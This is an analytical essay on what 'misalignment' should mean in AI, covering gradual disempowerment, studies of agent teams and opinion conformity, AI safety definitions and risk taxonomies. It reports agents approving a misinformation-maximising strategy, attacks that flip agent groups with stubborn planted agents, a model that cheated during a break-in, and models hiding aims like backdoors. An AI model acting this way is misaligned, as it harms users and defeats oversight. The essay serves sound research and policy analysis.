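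- Cultures need people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful it can become.
- States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces willing to follow orders. Governments that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

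AI could remove this dependence. If machines did most work better and more cheaply, a firm that kept its staff would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept human soldiers and administrators might fall behind its rivals. Labour's share of the economy would shrink, and most people's spending power with it. AI systems could pass ideas to one another, so an ideology that harmed people could survive without human followers. A government that taxed AI profits and used automated police would have less reason to educate its citizens or give way to their protests.

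Each system could then drift away from what people want. If an economy already rewards something harmful, such as selling addictive products, AI systems might also pursue that reward more effectively than people do.

Drift in one system can weaken the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can lobby against limits on it and pay for advertising that makes it popular. Repairs can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy food again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

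In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the worse one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Either loss of influence could be permanent, and either can happen while every AI system follows its own instructions.

The argument's doubtful step is the inference that a state that doesn't need its citizens will stop serving them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, although it was one before it found oil. Elections and laws can evidently protect people whose work the state doesn't need, at least for decades. Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people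 at once, but this also means that history can't settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the drift, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they report no measurements.

### Putting the argument in other words

If the word "misalignment" adds something to this argument, the argument should lose something when someone restates it without the word. The obvious substitutes are "externality" and "coordination failure". In a coordination failure, people each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

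The part of the argument about competition is easy to restate in other terms. Firms automate because their rivals do, as in the example of the hundred firms. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on rivalry between states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, restates much of the argument in terms of incentives. Institutions that compete for attention and speed come to treat human judgement as a burden, and the loss of human influence is a "rational institutional equilibrium". Sahoo's simulations show only what follows from the model's assumptions, but the restatement is intelligible.

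"Externality" covers less of the argument. Most people could be destitute even in an economy where somebody pays for every cost to outsiders. If AI did all work more cheaply than people can, those who own AI companies or land would prosper, and those who have only their labour to sell could not earn a living. Economists would still call this outcome efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. It would involve no externality and no failure to coordinate. Economists would describe it as a problem of distribution, and the usual remedy is to tax the owners and support everyone else.

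That remedy works only if a government wants to apply it. The levy on the hundred firms worked because the government was not competing with them and cared about the result. If the government no longer needs its citizens, the problem is a loss of political accountability, which requires yet another term.

| Part of the argument | Existing term | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and states automate because their rivals do | Coordination failure | An agreement or rule that binds them all |
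| Automation imposes costs on outsiders | Externality | A levy or a limit |
| People cannot earn a living | Unequal distribution | Taxes and income support |
| The state no longer needs its citizens | Loss of accountability | Stronger elections and constitutional limits |
| Companies use their wealth to shape the rules | Regulatory capture | Limits on lobbying |

So the translated version keeps the whole argument and is more helpful to someone who has to choose a remedy. But a person who worked through the table row by row could miss how the rows interact. For example, income support, the remedy in the third row, may make the fourth problem worse. The wide sense of "misalignment" encourages people to check the combined result, because it covers cases where the whole arrangement no longer gives them what they want.

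"Gradual disempowerment" encourages the same check and is more informative than "misaligned", because it means that people are losing power, not only that the result isn't what they want.

The wide sense doesn't seem to have led Kulveit and colleagues to treat the problem as one for engineers. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Most of their proposals are political, including taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and faster democratic procedures. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would draw on economics and ecology as well as computer science. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and that companies will have a strong reason to evade rules that greatly reduce their profits.

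### Teams that behave worse than their members

Gradual disempowerment is a forecast about whole societies. Researchers can more easily test the smaller claim that AI agents may behave acceptably alone but worse together.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that ran on the same model. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business plan. In one of these, the plan was for a regional bank that wanted to increase its market presence and profits, which Countrywide Financial had tried to do through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program recommended news from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and the other decided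 which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) on a limited budget.

Each consultancy team had agents with different jobs, such as research director or web-search intern, that emailed one another. A language model scored the plans from 1 to 7 for business value and for adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' plans had more business value but scored 2.92 points lower on the principles.

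Part of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score for principles. Among plans that attempted the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged 74 of the plans without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' plans an average of 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72.

The transcripts suggest two explanations. When a manager divided up the work, an agent assigned only a financial projection ignored the ethics of the plan, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents also failed to correct one another. Some that raised concerns got no response, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a colleague that had written a more balanced algorithm approved the strategy without comment.

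The researchers repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below those of single agents. For the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how many false stories the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
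| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. The study therefore shows that an agent's good behaviour sometimes doesn't carry over to a team, but not that this is usual. Developers have released several generations of models since, and the gap may differ in those.

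The single agents were not perfectly aligned either. Among plans that attempted the task of selling more painkillers, those from single agents averaged 5.16 out of 7 and those from teams averaged 3.42. Teamwork may therefore have magnified faults that the model already had.

### Agents that follow the majority

In a much simpler experiment, agents influenced one another only by stating opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50 agents that ran on the same model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

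The researchers described the choices with one formula. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). The probability that an agent chooses A is

½ × {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning towards A.

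Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. When 90% of the group supports B, the same agent chooses A only about 6% of the time, so the majority for B sustains itself even though every agent leans towards A. With β still at 2, a majority for B cannot last if agents lean towards A strongly enough to choose it more than about 74% of the time in an evenly split group.

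The models behaved much as the formula predicts. When groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some groups went one way and some the other. When 90% did, virtually every group stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, by contrast, the groups always returned to renewables.

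According to the formula, agents could get stuck on the side they would not otherwise favour for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. An attacker could exploit this by adding agents that never change their opinion and later removing them. In some cases, adding fewer than one such agent for every ten ordinary ones would be enough to permanently change the group's opinion.

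De Marzo and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", but they compare them only with the side that a group of the same agents would choose if it started evenly split. They didn't test whether that side was better by any human standard. Some switches, such as from preferring cats to preferring dogs, harm nobody. On the contested political questions, people disagree about which answer would be aligned. The experiment shows that a majority can reverse what agents would otherwise choose, which would be dangerous if it also reversed a decision to refuse a harmful request.

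Agents may also resist a majority better when a question has a correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that six models that could reliably solve the test tasks gave in to the group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the people the psychologist Solomon Asch tested against a unanimous majority. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, so the danger is probably greatest when an agent is unsure.

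These experiments are a good reason to test groups of agents, but a weaker reason to adopt the wide sense. Shen and colleagues measured departures from a developer's published principles, which is misalignment in the narrow sense. Each team worked on one task for one client, so an inspector can treat the team as the system. The narrow sense would miss these failures only if "a single system" had to mean a single agent.

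The majority effect is harder to fit into the narrow sense of "misalignment" if fifty different people own the agents and let them interact on a public forum. In that case, nobody has set a target for the group, and each owner can truthfully say that their agent passed its tests.

### Should the word cover every harm from AI?

A broader argument about how to define AI safety could also support the wide sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Their definition includes work on biased software and privacy breaches as well as on an AI takeover. They reject two narrower definitions that they find in practice, one that restricts the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems and one that restricts it to the methods of safety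 engineering.

They choose between definitions by asking whether each one explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a boundary between everyday and catastrophic harms would separate problems with the same cause. On the second, they argue that a narrow definition excludes some projects and experts before anyone has asked how much harm those projects and experts could prevent.

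Some people worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the field would still prioritize work on catastrophes wherever it prevented the most harm, but would no longer do so automatically.

This reply assumes that a broad field would rank projects by their merits. Funders cannot easily compare a study of hate speech with a study of AI takeover, and an organisation with a narrower task may do it better. Fearnley and Habli saw similar benefits in a broad concept of safety, but they also thought the broad concept had made responsibilities less clear.

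Even if the argument succeeds for "AI safety", only part of it carries over to "misalignment", because "AI safety" names a field of work and "misalignment" names something that has gone wrong. Medicine rightly covers every disease, but a diagnosis has to distinguish one disease from another. A broad field also makes a broad definition of "misalignment" less necessary. If AI safety covers every harm from AI, researchers in the field can study the hundred firms as an externality and the planning office as a backlog.

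The concern about exclusion still applies. A wider definition of alignment would let a study of the levy compete for money from the Alignment Project, but the funder could achieve the same by explicitly inviting research on aggregate harms.

The milder form of gradual disempowerment is hard to place in a field that deals only with harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include the private concentration of power in AI safety, but say that many questions about power and legitimacy fall outside it because they aren't naturally about reducing harm. If people live comfortably but no longer influence how their society develops, researchers could disagree about whether anyone has harmed them. The wide sense of "misalignment" avoids that disagreement, as long as people want to keep their influence.

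### When the AI Safety Institute changed its name

Britain narrowed a similar term in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the government's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute's concerns had included systemic discrimination.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that other programmes in the same department were dealing with those issues, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and continued to study risks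 that come from AI models themselves rather than from their users.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among the critics.

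The AI Security Institute's narrower name did not push aggregate harms out of its research. In May 2025, the institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which included a new programme on "societal resilience". The programme covers overreliance on AI, economic instability from changes in the labour market, and disruption to markets when many AI agents interact. The last of these is close to the wide sense of "misalignment", though the agenda does not use that word for it. The researchers planned to begin by collecting data and interviewing people about how they use AI. The institute also studies how AI might manipulate people, including for political ends. In mid-2026, it still listed societal resilience and manipulation on its website, alongside alignment and control.

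The case suggests that a narrower name doesn't necessarily displace wider research. But it is only one case, and it concerns the word "safety" rather than "misalignment". Ministers changed the name and the remit together, so the case doesn't show what effect the name alone would have had. A list of subjects also doesn't show how much money each receives.

Research on bias did leave the institute, and Kyle's assurance that it would continue elsewhere answers only part of the criticism. The institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. Researchers who study bias in another programme may have none of these. Research on a harm can therefore lose resources when an organisation changes its remit, even if the same people continue the work under the same name.

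### Doing without the word

Other fields study aggregate harms without naming them after individual failures. When doctors prescribe antibiotics to patients who need them, each patient benefits, but together the prescriptions help resistant bacteria spread. This harm is called antibiotic resistance rather than malpractice, because the doctors did nothing wrong, and it has its own researchers, funding and international agreements under that name.

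People who study AI could do the same. Großmann uses "emergent risks" for harms that arise from interactions among people, institutions and AI systems, and treats these as a likely source of major harm even if every system is aligned. The UK institute called them "systemic" in its grants. Researchers can use either term without calling an economy misaligned.

This reply works less well for harms that nobody has noticed yet, since a problem can get its own name only after somebody has identified it. Researchers ask what keeps AI systems doing what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues asked the same question about economies and states. The comparison may have helped them connect ideas that economists and political scientists had mostly studied apart. But people can make that comparison without calling every bad result a misalignment, and "gradual disempowerment" is a clearer name for the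 problem they identified.

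## Can qualified terms keep the distinctions without losing the wide questions?

Other writers have proposed terms for the whole range of failures that people now call misalignment. Some would replace the word, while others would keep it but require speakers to qualify it.

### Replacing the word

In 2024, Peli Grietzer and Tushita Jha argued against talking about a single "alignment problem". They listed six problems that people call by that name:

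1. preventing a takeover by AI agents
2. making AI systems' reasoning intelligible to people
3. making AI systems good at solving problems as specified
4. ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it
5. getting advanced AI agents to learn what humans value
6. ensuring that AI leads to good systemic and long-term outcomes

Grietzer and Jha worry that a single name leads people to assume that solving one of these problems would solve the rest. For example, if someone thinks an advanced AI will either share human values or try to take over, they will expect progress on the fifth problem to settle the first and the sixth. When the problems are listed separately, they have to defend that assumption.

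They also considered adding an "institutional alignment problem", which would have been close to the wide sense. They were wary of it because the term implies that good institutions work by getting people to pursue a goal chosen in advance. Their list keeps the wide questions but puts most of them under the sixth problem, so polarisation and the losses of the hundred firms again share a label.

A proposal from online discussions of AI safety uses two words instead of one. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends, whether good or bad. "Goalcraft" means working out which goals for AI would lead to the best outcomes. The terms were proposed because nearly all technical work concerns aimability, where researchers can quickly improve a measurement and publish a paper. If one word covers both tasks, people may not notice that hardly anyone is working on goalcraft.

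The two tasks may be hard to separate. Grietzer and Jha point out that a goal might be easy to instil with one training method and very hard with another. Engineers who choose a method may therefore also be restricting which goals they can instil.

### Adding a qualifier

Jha and colleagues would keep the word "alignment" but make it more specific. Researchers who want to prevent a takeover often study the apparent goals of today's models as a stand-in for those of future ones. Jha and colleagues suggest calling this "preference alignment", meaning that a model has something like preferences and that these are desirable by some standard. Critics could then question whether the model has preferences at all, without first arguing about how likely a takeover is. They also want researchers to be equally specific with policymakers, who otherwise cannot tell what evidence a concern requires or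 what would address it.

Qualifiers can become ambiguous too. For Jha and colleagues, "positive alignment" concerns the properties people want an AI system to have, and "negative alignment" the properties they don't want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) instead uses "positive alignment" for AI that helps people flourish and "negative alignment" for preventing harm. A feed that maximises clicks as its owner asked would succeed at positive alignment in Jha and colleagues' sense but probably fail in the 2026 paper's sense.

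Dönmez and Falenska ask for more than an adjective. They want researchers to specify four things:

- the behaviour they want from the system
- the normative concept behind it, such as a value or a social norm
- how they model and test it
- the theory that justifies these choices

Researchers should also state whose judgments they used and how they handled disagreement. A reader could then see, for example, that a model described as "safe" had met the standards of only one population. Dönmez and Falenska concede that greater precision doesn't settle which norms should govern AI.

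Their framework also describes the behaviour of AI systems one at a time, so it has no obvious place for a harm that many systems cause together. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It proposes three dimensions of its own, including the audience, which can range from the mass public to a single pair.

A precise definition can also leave out the disputed cases. *Follow the Norm* (2026) counts a model as misaligned only if it breaks a norm, causes harm and gives a self-interested justification. By this test, a model that breaks a norm of loyalty to report fraud is not misaligned, which seems right. But the polarising feed, which obeys its owner, is not misaligned either. The paper acknowledges that following a norm too rigidly can do harm, but its experiments don't cover such cases.

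### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sort risks by cause without using the word "misalignment". At the time, most people divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective to account for the incentives that push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices.

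One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit, and better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

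Each term suggests whose behaviour to change. "Misuse" draws attention to a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and "accident" to an engineer's skill or caution. "Structure" fits cases where changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk, so everybody's behaviour has to change together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this requires social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

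But the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate kind of risk. The Uber crash involved both poor judgment by engineers and bad incentives. If most risks are mixed like this, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

The labels can also affect blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), complains that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable even when developers failed to take an obvious risk seriously. Rohin Shah replied that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but worried that people who hear "accident" will ask developers to be more careful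 and overlook the incentives against caution.

A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a finer scale from law, which grades a harm by what people knew:

- **Intent:** they wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** they knew it would be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** they knew there was a chance of it.
- **Negligence:** they should have known there was a chance of it.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected them to know.

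This scale works well for the feed. An owner who knows that the feed polarises people and carries on has oblique intent, while an owner who never checked may be negligent. The scale is less useful for the hundred firms, because each may know exactly how much its system harms the others and still break no rule.

### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

Some harms require several causes together. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, who can save his struggling business by buying an AI to plan its strategy. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but buys one anyway. That outcome requires both Bob's selfish choice and the AI's strange goals, and perhaps also a mistake by the legislators who left the decision to Bob. Grace doubts that anyone could sensibly classify it as misuse, misalignment or accident alone.

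Richard Ngo made a more radical suggestion in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research at OpenAI. As AI systems become agents, misusing one increasingly means telling it to do something harmful on its own. What happens after that instruction may look much the same as if the AI had chosen the harm itself.

Many defences are also the same. For example, detecting a model that hides its aims until the right moment is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger somebody planted in a model. Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. Ngo thinks who the group is often matters more than whether humans or AIs lead it. Restricting access to AI models might stop terrorists from building bioweapons, but it would not stop a government that already has the models, and it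 could deprive others of a defence.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give a reason to keep misalignment distinct from misuse. A very capable AI that reliably obeys people is less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to a person who wants to seize power. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who uses a single word for both dangers could miss this trade-off.

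Ngo's term also suits security teams better than courts, because a security team can stop a break-in without knowing whether a human ordered it, but a court needs to know that to assign responsibility.

### The proposals applied to the four cases

Each cell in the table gives the name of the failure, whom it points to and the remedy it suggests. Most cells apply a proposal to a case that its authors did not discuss.

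| Proposal | Hugging Face break-in | Polarising feed | Patrol model | Hundred firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate problems | Takeover risk or failure at the task; developer; retraining and containment | Bad systemic outcome; owner and institutions; different incentives | Failure at the task or bad systemic outcome; developer or police; corrected records or new policy | Bad systemic outcome; institutions; new rules |
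| Aimability and goalcraft | Aimability; developer; retraining | Goalcraft; owner; new objective | Either; developer or police; corrected records or new goal | Perhaps goalcraft; each firm; new goals that firms would undo |
| Qualified "alignment" | Task reliability or takeover avoidance; developer; retraining and containment | Social judiciousness; owner; new objective | Social judiciousness; developer; better data | Social judiciousness; every firm; no clear remedy |
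| Accident, misuse and structure | Accident and structure; engineers and lawmakers; more care and stricter rules | Structure, or misuse if the owner knows; lawmakers or owner; regulation or penalties | Accident; engineers; more robust design | Structure; government; a rule for all firms |
| Misaligned coalition | Possibly a coalition; the whole group; monitoring and security | No answer | No answer | No answer |

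Dönmez and Falenska's framework has no row because it sets out what researchers should specify and doesn't classify failures. Ngo's term doesn't apply to three cases because nobody in them is trying to grab power.

Two answers can be better than one. The Hugging Face break-in involved both a model that cheated and a company that tested it with weak safeguards, so a label that pointed only to the engineers would miss the model's cheating. In the patrol case, two answers usually mean the police have not said what they want the software to achieve.

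A single answer can also mislead. Jha and colleagues describe predictive policing as a problem of biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data, but cleaning the old records would not stop the feedback loop.

The hundred firms are the hardest case for terms that describe AI systems. By the standard of Jha and colleagues' term "social judiciousness", every firm's system falls short, but that doesn't show what any firm should do. "Structure" is a better term here because it explains why changing one firm would achieve little, which is a reason to consider a levy or another rule that binds them all.

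### A claim stated in full

People can also keep the word "misaligned" and complete the claim by specifying what is misaligned, with what target, when someone set that target, who can change the misaligned thing, and who is responsible for it.

Saying that a click-maximising feed is "misaligned with society" identifies the feed but gives only a vague target. Suppose instead that a regulator sets a limit in January, before a new version of the feed goes live. The owner must show a random sample of users their posts in chronological order, while everyone else gets the click-maximising ranking. After six months, both groups rate how warmly they feel towards supporters of the opposing party, from 0 to 100. The ranking may lower the average rating by at most 2 points compared with chronological order. In July, the measured drop is 5 points.

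| Part of the claim | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is misaligned? | The ranking system on this platform |
| With what target? | A fall in warmth of no more than 2 points |
| Fixed when? | In January, before the launch |
| Who can change it? | The owner, who chooses what the ranking maximises, and the regulator, who can order a change |
| Who must answer for it? | The owner for the ranking, and the regulator if it ignores the result |

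By the owner's target of more clicks, the same feed is still aligned.

The date matters especially here because the feed may change its users' standards, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". If the target were whatever level of hostility users found acceptable in July, the feed could meet it by getting them used to hostility.

The last two parts of the claim are separate because the person who can change a system may not be the one who must answer for it. An engineer might be able to change the ranking in an afternoon but lack the authority to do so. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between alignment, which concerns whether a model will behave well, and accountability, which concerns what happens when it doesn't and which only the surrounding institution can provide. Someone who says the owner "must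 answer" should therefore specify whether the duty is legal or moral.

Stated this precisely, the complaint about the feed fits the narrow sense of "misalignment", because one system has departed from a stated target. The same form works for the wide sense. For the hundred firms, the misaligned thing is their combined use of the AI system. The target, fixed before the first adoption, could be that together they end up no worse off than if none of them had adopted it. They end up 485 worse off. The government can change this with a levy, and is politically accountable if it knows about the loss and does nothing.

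### Which worries remain

A full claim largely removes the worry that the concept is too vague to test. Anyone with access to the ratings can check whether the ranking exceeded the limit, and the claim would be false if warmth towards opponents had fallen by only 1 point. People can still disagree about whether 2 points was the right limit, or whether this warmth is a good measure of polarisation.

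The risk of sending work to the wrong discipline mostly remains, because a full claim need not include a cause. Someone may know that the owner can change the ranking, but not whether engineers lack a less divisive alternative or the owner prefers the income from clicks. Engineers can help with the first problem, but the second needs a rule or a change in how the platform earns money. Adding the cause would help, but people often learn it only after an investigation. No one knows whether a funder who read the full claim would still pass it to machine learning researchers because it contained the word "misaligned".

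The claim makes it harder to shift blame, because it names the people who can act. The owner could still call the result an accident or an industry-wide problem, but would have to explain why the ranking stayed in place. Some laws also make the label matter less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination in important decisions that automated systems influence. The law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. It would not cover the feed, but a legislature could apply the same principle more widely.

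Companies can still choose a target that suits them. If the owner had set the limit instead of the regulator, it could have picked 10 points and truthfully announced that the feed was aligned. A full claim would state the generous limit, but readers who stopped at the word "aligned" would miss it.
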